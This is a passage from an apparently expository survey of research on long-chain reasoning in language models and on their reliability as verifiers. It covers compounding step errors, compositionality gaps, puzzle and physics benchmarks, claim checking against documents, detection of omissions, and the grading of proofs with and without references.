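Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the tests measured something else and that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most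 five pairs across, but the original test included more pairs and counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version. Their main finding for this puzzle still holds, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that the lists of moves were too long to write, but the limit of 64,000 tokens can't explain a collapse at 8 or 9 disks. At about 10 tokens per move, 8 disks take only about 2,600 tokens and 12 take 41,000. The list first exceeds the limit at 13 disks, which take 82,000. Lawsen answered that models cut their lists short before they have to, and one output did contain the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But stopping early can't be the main explanation either, because it would leave an incomplete list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong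 moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 that 8 disks require.

Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, and several models wrote correct programs for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may remember it. Still, a model that can write it has the method. The models of early 2025 could not apply a method thousands of times without a mistake.

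### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. It then gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, all of 50 steps succeed 61% of the time and all of 100 steps succeed 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls to s:

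H = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Increasing the accuracy per step to 99.9% raises this to 693 steps, ten times as many, for the same chance of success. A test with short problems would hardly show the improvement.

The Tower of Hanoi results fit this formula only in part. If half of all attempts have gone wrong by move 40, the error rate is about 1.7% per move, and only 1.2% of attempts would get through 255 moves. A constant, low error rate would therefore look like a collapse. But at the same rate, only 58% of attempts would get through the 31 moves for 5 disks, where Claude was nearly perfect. Its error rate per move must have been higher on the 255-move puzzle.

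Sinha and colleagues looked for the reason with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. When they answered without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

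Mistakes also led to more mistakes. The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion weights, which were almost perfectly accurate after an error-free history, did worse after a faulty one. The formula, which assumes independent errors, was too optimistic for these models.

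The formula is too pessimistic for a model that corrects itself. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but catches 90% of these mistakes before building on them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%. The formula is also too pessimistic when errors share a cause. If a model misreads a rule in one run out of a hundred and applies it wrongly throughout that run, but otherwise makes no mistakes, it gets 99% of all steps right and completes 99% of its runs, however long they are.

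To correct itself, though, a model has to verify its own work and recognise its mistakes. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem in the running-total task, and Lin, Le Bras and colleagues found only marginal gains from such instructions in *ZebraLogic*. Training a model to reason worked better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. But Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that these models never referred back to their earlier answers, so the models may have avoided the effect by ignoring the old errors rather than spotting them.

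The researchers also gave models lists of words and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that answered immediately, such as DeepSeek-V3, could not get beyond six words. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and uncorrected, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. The numbers can be added in any order, so the task has many steps but does not require a long chain of steps that depend on each other. GPT-5's result shows that by August 2025, when OpenAI released it, a few thousand easy steps were no longer an obstacle in themselves.

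### Two easy steps of different kinds

Other failures occur in chains too short for errors to accumulate. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 260 two-step questions, which each require a choice based on common sense and then one arithmetic operation. For example, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. How many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones have to be stored there? Answering requires picking out the drill, the cords and the leaf blower, then adding 1, 3 and 1.

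The test also included each step as a separate question. In the arithmetic version, the question already specifies the items to count. The test covered 61 open models with up to 141 billion weights and 45 people without special expertise. All the models wrote out their reasoning, and the people could not use calculators or web search.

| | First step | Second step | Both steps, asked separately | Combined question |
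|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 84% | 68% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 96% | 90% | 73% |
| People | 84% | 89% | 79% | 83% |

On average, 16 representative models got both steps right 80% of the time and the combined question right 51% of the time. Alazraki and colleagues call this difference of 29 percentage points the compositionality gap, and the people tested had no such gap. Compounding errors can't explain the models' gap, because the 80% counts only cases where both steps were right. The gap that Press and colleagues defined is a ratio, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

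When both steps were of the same kind, the models did almost as well on the whole problem as on its parts. On MultiArith, which chains two arithmetic operations, the average gap was below one point. On Bamboogle, which chains two facts, the models got both parts right in 53% of cases and the whole question right in 52%. Two-hop questions that models fail without written reasoning are thus little harder than their parts once a model can write down the entity that links the two facts.

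For example, Llama 3.3 70B failed a mixed question about a fitness app that awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When the model only had to pick out the qualifying events, it correctly counted ten players in a basketball match and excluded it. In the mixed question, it argued that a session might include several matches, and awarded the medals. The length of the questions explains only a small part of the problem, since adding the irrelevant numbers to the commonsense question lowered this model's accuracy from 94% to 92%, though smaller models lost more.

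Alazraki and colleagues suggest that mixed questions are rare in training data and that the models process them as pure arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the units most relevant to the combined question overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step and by only 3% with those for the commonsense step. They examined the units of only two models. The 61 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the limit of 2,048 tokens may have cut off some of the reasoning models. In a preliminary run with OpenAI and Google models, none got more than 72% of the combined questions right. The gap is well established for models of that generation, but it may have closed since.

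A program can fail verification even when each routine it calls is correct. In the language Dafny, a programmer states what a routine requires and what it guarantees, and a checker proves that the code meets this specification. When one routine calls another, the checker generally relies on the second routine's guarantee and doesn't look at its code. For example, a routine might compute the distance between two integers and guarantee only that the result is an integer, which the checker accepts because it is true. Another routine computes square roots and requires an input that isn't negative. If a program passes the distance to the square root routine, the checker will reject the program because the guarantee doesn't rule out a negative distance.

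*Re:Form* (2025) introduces DafnyComp, a benchmark of larger programs assembled from simple functions in existing datasets and translated into Dafny. A model that writes specifications for these programs has to describe each function correctly, as on a test of single functions, and also consider what each function needs from the others.

### Hard puzzles and long proofs in 2026

Results on difficult puzzles changed abruptly within 2026. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested leading models on three sets in April and again, with newer models, in October:

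| Puzzle set | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (April) | GPT-6 Astra (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0% | 68% |
| Snowflake | 0% | 100% |
| Maze-Hard | 0% | 26% |

The April figures cover 200 puzzles per set, and the October figures cover the first 50 of each set. Service errors cut off Astra's attempts at six sudoku puzzles, which lowered its score. At least four of its other failures were finished grids that repeated a number in a row, column or box. Checking the grids against the rules would have exposed these repeats, so Astra either did not check them or checked them incorrectly.

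*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses puzzles that people wrote for each other, including wordplay and ciphers. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of a sample of 255, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%, and its predecessor Opus 4.8 solved 62.9%. These puzzles test more than deduction, and 163 of them date from 2020 or earlier, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

Models do less well on plain deduction from rules. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave eight frontier models sets of facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and asked whether a statement was provable. The proofs were simple chains without loops or negation. Beyond a depth of 10 steps, accuracy fell towards chance. Most of the errors were wrong answers of "unprovable", which the models gave more often as the proofs got longer. In their reasoning,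 the models often said that facts were missing when they were present. Longer proofs usually come with longer texts, so the researchers varied the two separately and found that each reduced accuracy by about the same amount. A verifier biased towards "unprovable" would reject many sound arguments.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about depth, finding that the length of a simple chain was not the main difficulty for the 16 open models it tested. The two studies set different tasks, which may explain the conflict. In the Prolog test, a model that loses track of the chain can answer "unprovable". In the other test, most problems have a definite answer at the end of the chain, so a model may be less likely to stop early.

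The 16 models were bad at noticing contradictory premises. Models without special reasoning training almost never noticed them and usually derived an answer anyway. Reasoning models noticed them more often, but still far from reliably, and detection depended on where the contradiction appeared in the text. The models could chain rules into a conclusion but often missed that two of the given statements were inconsistent, which is the reverse of their reputation. They might well have answered correctly if asked directly about the two statements, but here they had to make the comparison unprompted, and the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of premises.

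### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

The strongest evidence that models can now carry out long chains of reasoning comes from research problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 calculations collected from specialists across theoretical physics. The answers are numbers or formulas that can't be guessed, and none was public when the researchers ran the tests. They converted nearly all of the formulas into numbers so that a program could compare a model's result with the reference. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

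One problem asks for a quantity in a four-dimensional spacetime that an earlier paper had calculated in five dimensions. The solver has to find the method, derive the four-dimensional equations, write a program to solve them, handle the end points carefully because the equations are ill-behaved there, and extract the answer. This took one of the earlier paper's authors about a day.

The agents (models with access to tools) could write and run their own programs. In one condition they could also search the web.

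| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which no agent solved. The task is to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the wording is slightly misleading. If a typical problem takes 30 dependent steps, a 98% success rate would mean that fewer than one step in a thousand contains an error that the agent doesn't repair. The programs explain part of this accuracy, since a computer doesn't slip in the middle of a long calculation. Lawsen had found the same with the Tower of Hanoi, where a model that can leave the repetitive part to a program only has to get the method right.

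Errors still compounded in the weaker agents' work. GLM got a sign wrong early in a group of linked problems and carried the mistake into the rest. This is largely why it scored lower with web search than without.

At first, Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected them, Astra's answers were right in every case. A verifier that compared Astra's answers with the original references would have rejected correct work, even if it compared them perfectly. Rechecking disagreements would not reveal mistakes that an expert and the model share.

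### Repeated runs and changed problems

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition. In a single run, 49 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true success rate between about 89% and almost 100%. The average also does not show how reliable Astra is on any one problem. If it always solves the same 49 problems and always fails the other, it would solve 98% of them ten times in a row. If it has a 98% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would be expected to solve only 82% of them ten times in a row. AI systems' proofs of major theorems do not establish this reliability either, because a proof requires only one success among many attempts.

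Comparing the two conditions is a rough substitute for running the test twice. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems in each condition, but not the same 46. With web search, it repeatedly hit its output limit on a problem it solved without search. Without web search, it made an error setting up an equation that it had set up correctly with search. The total can therefore stay the same while results on individual problems change, which makes it an unreliable guide to any particular answer.

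There is less evidence on whether models still succeed when a problem is reworded, but *TheoPhysEval* tests something close to this, because many contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had already published. An agent that matches patterns, as Dziri and colleagues described, would probably reproduce the published solution. Gemini and GLM did so in the spacetime problem, where they used the formulas for five dimensions although the question was about four. Astra adapted the formulas correctly. Opus also got that problem right, but on another it used the starting values from a related paper instead of those in the prompt. It did not make this mistake without web access.

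## Tests of judging whether two texts agree

The other half of the claim is that language models reliably judge whether two texts agree. Researchers test this by asking models whether two texts mean the same thing, whether one follows from the other, or whether a source document supports a claim. Answering any of these questions can require hidden inference, as the claim about Ilse's permit did, so equal scores on two tests may reflect quite different skills.

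### Paraphrase and entailment

Two texts are paraphrases if each follows from the other, as with "Ilse reports to Mara" and "Mara is Ilse's boss." *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses this definition in a prompt for a model that judges reworded questions. Its criteria also require the new wording to leave out nothing important and add nothing irrelevant. Similarity is a looser notion. "Ilse needs a permit" and "Ilse doesn't need a permit" share a topic and nearly all their words, so a judge of similarity might rate them highly even though they contradict each other.

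Recent scores on ordinary paraphrases are hard to find. *SPARTA* (2025) used a language model to check that reworded instructions for an image-analysis system kept their meaning, which was difficult enough to require extra filters. One rewording described a sauce so vaguely that it could equally have meant oil or dressing. These rewordings came from programs searching for ways to make the system fail, so everyday paraphrases are probably easier to judge.

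In an entailment test, a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) quotes a standard example in which "A soccer game with multiple males playing" supports "Some men are playing a sport". The same premise would contradict "Nobody is playing a sport" and leave open whether it is raining. The official label for the first hypothesis depends on the males being men, though the premise would also fit a match between boys.

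People disagree about many such pairs. ChaosNLI collects 100 human labels for each of several thousand pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such disagreement persists with more annotators, so it isn't just noise around one true label. A model whose answer differs from the official label on these pairs isn't necessarily wrong.

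Scores for the leading models of 2026 on the standard entailment sets are scarce too. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* argues that models still do much worse than people when an inference depends on specialised knowledge. Part of its evidence comes from BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, and that part can't establish whether the claim holds for current models.

### Claims checked against a document

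There is far more recent evidence on checking claims against documents. In one case, a model answered that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, but according to an official source, it is free. A checker has to find the relevant passage and then compare it with the claim.

The main public ranking, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. Its test set contains 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that guesses at random or accepts everything scores 50%.

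Specialised models have done well at this since 2024, when MiniCheck, a small model trained on synthetic examples, matched GPT-4. By mid-November 2026, as Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report, the best published average was 79.5%. It belonged to a model with 27 billion weights that returns probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models from different companies, reached the same score. They also tested the three models separately on a sample of 2,992 claims:

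| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised model A | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| Specialised model B | 89.0% | 66.6% |
| General-purpose frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The frontier model accepted about 20% of the unsupported claims and rejected about 20% of the supported ones, which most people would not call reliable. Hobbs and Hinson used only one prompt, so a better one might have helped. They did not name the model.

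People seem to agree with each other more often than that. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims, including the one about ambulances. Two additional annotators relabelled 50 of the claims with the relevant passage in front of them, and both agreed with the original label on 94%. Checking a claim against a supplied passage is easier than searching a long document, and the figure comes from a different benchmark, so it is only a rough guide to how a careful person would score on LLM-AggreFact.

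All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were worse at checking claims that directly answered the user's question than at checking supplementary claims. This matters because an error in the main answer does the most harm. The models were also less accurate when they had to find the relevant content in longer sources or in several sources. The four open models also did worse when they were given the surrounding question and answer along with the claim.

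On LLM-AggreFact, results vary widely between datasets. The leading systems score about 90% on REVEAL, which comes from a benchmark for checking reasoning chains, and about 60% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. Another dataset, AggreFact-CNN, pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. The errors that model A missed there were mostly single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries, such as two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer whom the article never names. The model accepted 488 of the 501 supported summaries but rejected only 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. Its plain accuracy was 91%, barely more than the 90% it would have scored by accepting every summary.

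The combined system caught 33 of the 57. It was right about 15 summaries that model A got wrong, in eight cases because it read the summary one sentence at a time. The frontier model also did fairly well on these articles, with a balanced accuracy of 75% on the sampled summaries. All these scores are imprecise, though, because there were so few unsupported summaries.

### From matching words to chaining facts

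If comparing two texts is hard because it requires hidden inference, accuracy should be highest when the texts share their wording, lower when a claim is a paraphrase, lower still when it requires one inference, and lowest when it requires several inferences across passages. The evidence for this order is weak because results at the different levels come from different datasets, models and scoring methods, and most datasets don't record how much inference each claim requires.

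*FactCG* (2025) estimates it by having a language model break the text into triples, such as (Ilse, reports to, Mara), select those that a checker would need for the claim, and count how many are connected. But connected facts need not depend on each other, as in "Ilse is a contractor and lives in Leeds", where the two facts only share a subject.

HoVer gives the most direct evidence. It contains more than 26,000 claims, written so that checking one can require facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. One claim is about what the 1997 "Rookie of the Year" in a racing series drove, but it doesn't name him. A checker has to identify the driver, called the bridge entity, before it can check what he drove.

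Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectFact*, ran several checkers on 4,000 HoVer claims and supplied the relevant evidence each time, so the checkers didn't have to search for it. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims:

| Checker | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, trained on entailment | 73.9 | 63.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 59.7 |
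| GPT-4o-mini | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| ReflectFact, using GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Every checker did worse as the number of hops grew. The same happened on EX-FEVER, a similar dataset, where GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 80.1 at two hops to 72.1 at three. These models compare texts less accurately when the comparison requires combining more steps.

Chaining may not account for the whole decline, because claims with more hops also come with more text to read and more details that could be wrong. ReflectFact identifies the unnamed entity first, puts its name into the claim, checks each part separately and then reviews its own steps. If chaining were the only difficulty, this should have helped most on the longest chains, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 6.6 points at two hops and 4.9 at four. Zhao and colleagues classified 33 of the 40 errors they examined as invented facts and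 4 as logical mistakes.

Naming the bridge entity can even hide the error. One claim described the film *War Dogs* as "a 2017 American black comedy crime film", which gives the wrong year. An earlier system replaced the whole description with the title, which removed the wrong year before it could be checked.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these results can't show how the models of late 2026 would do. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models, but on answering questions instead of checking claims. When the documents were free of clutter, models from six laboratories correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups. They did worst on questions that needed four or five. GLM got 82% of the four-step questions right, and Anthropic's Fable got 68% when the evidence was buried in other material, though both did slightly better at five steps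 than at four. The step counts describe how the questions were designed, and some questions may have had shortcuts. Accuracy in current models still seems to fall as the number of steps increases, but from a higher starting point.

The other end of the proposed order is wrong, because models have done badly on some comparisons that require no inference.

### What a text leaves out

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list exactly what was missing. Its 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes from GitHub. It scored answers with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing.

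| Model (2025) | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |

A simple program could do this perfectly. The models detected additions much more easily than omissions. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, all three models they tested scored close to 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes.

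Fu and colleagues suspect that attention is responsible. A model can attend to an inserted line because it has a position in the text, but a deleted line has none. To test this, they marked each gap with a placeholder, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. Written reasoning raised scores by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 extra tokens per task. The placeholder result fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model can also find a visible marker without comparing the documents. Fu and colleagues tested only models from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

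Outside such tests, the missing item is usually a fact that could be worded in many ways. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) studied software that listens to medical consultations and writes notes. They created 500 pairs of notes, identical except that one note in each pair omitted, added or altered a fact. A judge model read the transcript and scored both notes. It succeeded if it scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

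Across eight prompts, the judge succeeded on 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of the omissions. A judge from another company showed the same contrast. When the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, the judge did little better than chance even with the best prompt. These judges did not write out their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In an earlier study of draft messages to patients, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

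Fox and colleagues found that changing the task helped more than rewording the prompt. They had a system list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which replaced one open question with many small comparisons. This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure and let the model reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, so it still missed most omissions.

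*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same imbalance. When models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, they found wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from worked solutions to maths problems and asked four judges with up to 26 billion weights whether the answer followed. The judges accepted 78% to 99% of these solutions. Accepting one is defensible when the reader can fill in the missing step, because the answer still follows. The result therefore shows that these judges rarely object to gaps, but it does not show that they accept invalid arguments.

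### Contradictions, negation and small changes

A contradiction between two given sentences is easy to look for, but a document of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs. A checker that compared every pair and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise a false alarm in more than 99% of consistent documents of that length.

In tests, older models both missed contradictions and raised false alarms. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), models found between 0.6% and 46% of contradictions within a single document, and contradictions between two documents were the easiest kind to detect. Models were better at noticing conflicts between important statements than between minor ones. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) used documents into which people had introduced one contradictory sentence. In one set of runs, GPT-4o flagged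 77% to 79% of these documents, but also 28% to 30% of the consistent ones.

These figures don't isolate the effect of distance. A contradiction may be hard to find because the conflicting statements are far apart, because the document has many other sentences, or because the prompt doesn't specify where to look. In the 2026 tests of rule-based reasoning, models often derived answers from inconsistent premises, which suggests that the last of these matters even in short texts.

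Adding a single negating word can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "Zully donated her kidney" becomes "Zully never donated her kidney". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not", which suggests that the models did not understand both forms equally well.

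Small open models may get the meaning right internally and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found components in such models that handle negation correctly, for example by representing "not gas" in a way that promotes liquids and solids. Attention in the late layers then favoured a simpler association. Disabling those parts of the attention greatly improved accuracy, which is good evidence that they caused the errors.

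Frontier models appear steadier, at least on one specialised task. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on all 120 problems when the prompt left open how to interpret negations that depend on each other in a loop. But this agreement shows a shared default reading, so a person who intended a different one would get the wrong conclusion from both models.

Small numerical changes still cause errors in late 2026, as the wrong times and quantities in news summaries show. Comparing the digits mechanically does not easily fix this. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a rule that does so, but on the full test set it rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones.

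Shared wording probably also causes false acceptances. A summary that swaps the two sides in a dispute has the same names and verbs as the article and differs only in who did what. Specialised model A missed errors of this kind. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models' handling of metaphor depends more on surface features than on deep understanding. But neither result separates the effect of shared words from that of length or subject. A cleaner test would keep the meaning fixed and vary only the number of words the two texts share.

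### Why some comparisons are easy

Parallel lookup explains much of this pattern. A model can find two items independently and then match them, as small models learned to do when comparing ages. An added or altered fact in the note gives the model something to look up in the source, but an omission does not. Checking one fact at a time helps because each check has a definite target. But if parallel lookup worked perfectly, a model could check every detail of a summary at once and would miss single wrong details less often than models do now.

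It also helps that both texts are in the prompt, because models do much worse when they must chain facts stored in their weights than when they can read those facts. This can't be the whole explanation, because both documents were present in AbsenceBench and all the necessary evidence was present in HoVer. Niwa and colleagues' results suggest that performance depends mainly on whether the model can find the relevant passage.

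Training also matters. A specialised model with 27 billion weights scores about as well on LLM-AggreFact as a frontier model, so much of the skill doesn't require the most capable systems. At the top of the ranking, the average scores of models from several companies are within about one point of each other. Either these models share the same weaknesses, or disputed labels are lowering all their scores. Data on how often people agree about the same claims could help decide between these explanations.

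Finally, comparison looks easier because of how researchers score it. Someone who guesses between "supported" and "unsupported" is right half the time, while a guess at the answer to an open two-hop question is almost always wrong. Suppose a checker truly settles a share k of the claims and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is then

k + (1 − k)/2

Under this simple model, the frontier model's 80% on LLM-AggreFact means it settles about 60% of the claims. If we treat GPT-4o-mini's HoVer scores as ordinary accuracy with equal numbers of true and false claims, the share it settles falls from 53% at two hops to 38% at four. The eight-point drop in its score therefore means it settles over a quarter fewer claims.

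## Tests of language models as verifiers

Several studies had the same model judge the same answers with and without a reference for comparison. How much the reference helps depends on what the model is judging.

### Matching an answer to a reference

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* ran this comparison on the hardest questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote the answers, and a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions determined which were correct. Other models graded the answers in two ways. As judges, they saw only the question and the answer. As matchers, they also saw the reference answer and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

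The researchers measured agreement with the true verdicts using Scott's π:

π = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of verdicts that agree, and E is the share that would agree by chance. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, scored 0.72 as a judge, without a reference, and 0.98 as a matcher, with one. A version of Qwen3 almost 400 times smaller, with 1.7 billion weights, scored 0.97 as a matcher, well above DeepSeek-V3's score as a judge.

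No program can check answers in most other subjects, so the researchers graded responses to two broader question sets by hand. Recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, while judges that had no reference answer agreed poorly with the human graders. The researchers say matchers from two years earlier would have done much worse. Yan and colleagues also concluded that reference answers are important for verification.

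Checking a final answer against a reference does not test the reasoning. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), experts read the working behind answers to competition problems. When solutions needed a valid proof as well as the right answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8%. A matcher that compares only final answers would pass all of those faulty solutions. It will also reject correct work if the reference is wrong, as some of the experts' solutions in *TheoPhysEval* were.

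### Can a model judge what it cannot solve?

If a judge without a reference could check an answer only by solving the problem itself and comparing results, it would be reliable only on questions it can answer. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for this from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), which found that judges fail on problems beyond their own ability.

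Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared how well models solve problems with how well they judge answers, using 37 open models with up to 72 billion weights and nine sets of questions. Each judge reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate judges, but the benefit of judging also depended on the task.

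Judging was most useful on sudoku, logic problems and mathematics, where checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It was less useful on questions about science, social science or everyday knowledge, where a model that lacks the relevant fact usually can't check an answer just by reading it.

Models don't always make even the easy checks, as GPT-6 Astra's sudoku grids with repeated numbers showed.

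### Grading competition proofs

A reference is harder to use when the answer is a proof, because a valid proof may differ from the reference. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7. Six models then scored the same proofs with four levels of help. The help included marking schemes, which list the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them.

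| What the judge received | o3: average error | o3: average bias | DeepSeek-R1: average error | DeepSeek-R1: average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.84 | +2.58 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 2.74 | +2.45 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.30 | +0.42 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.36 | +0.73 |

The figures are in points, and a positive bias means the judge scored too high. Most of the over-scoring was on bad proofs. With general instructions only, o3 scored proofs in the 0 to 2 range an average of 1.7 points too high, and it scored good proofs 0.8 points lower than when it had both kinds of help.

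Ma and colleagues' explanation is that a judge without a reference can't tell how far a proof has got. A weak attempt may contain many true statements and correct calculations but never reach the hard part. For example, one marking scheme gives at most 3 of 7 points to a proof that stops after a certain counting argument, however well it presents that argument. A judge with this scheme only has to check which of the listed steps the proof contains.

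Some of the improvement may come from shared conventions, because the experts had used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its scores moved away from the experts'. Two reasonable schemes can divide the points differently, so a judge may disagree with the experts without missing an error.

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded too generously. Without a reference solution, it was good at separating correct or nearly correct proofs from the rest, but it gave too many points to proofs that deserved between 0 and 4. On one set of olympiad solutions, its score was within one point of the human score 32% of the time, compared with 56% for giving every solution the most common score.

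Mahdavi and colleagues gave the model many known solutions to each problem to help it handle proofs that take different routes. The model groups the solutions by approach and picks the group closest to the submitted proof. It then breaks that approach into main steps, divides the 7 points among them, and looks for errors in the proof and contradictions with the reference. The resulting scores agreed better with human scores.

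If a judge only has to say whether a proof is correct, a reference solution seems to matter much less. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges with experience of olympiad competitions, who labelled more than 5,000 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The researchers then tested models on 292 of these proofs, first without the official solution and then with it:

| Judge | Accuracy without the solution | Accuracy with it |
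|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1's 8-billion-weight version | 70.7% | 75.4% |

The differences are not statistically significant, which is compatible with the results on scoring. A judge can reject a proof because of one false step, which it can often find by reading the proof alone. Giving partial credit also requires identifying what the proof is missing, which the reference shows. The reference probably made such a difference on MATH because a final answer alone contains no steps to check.

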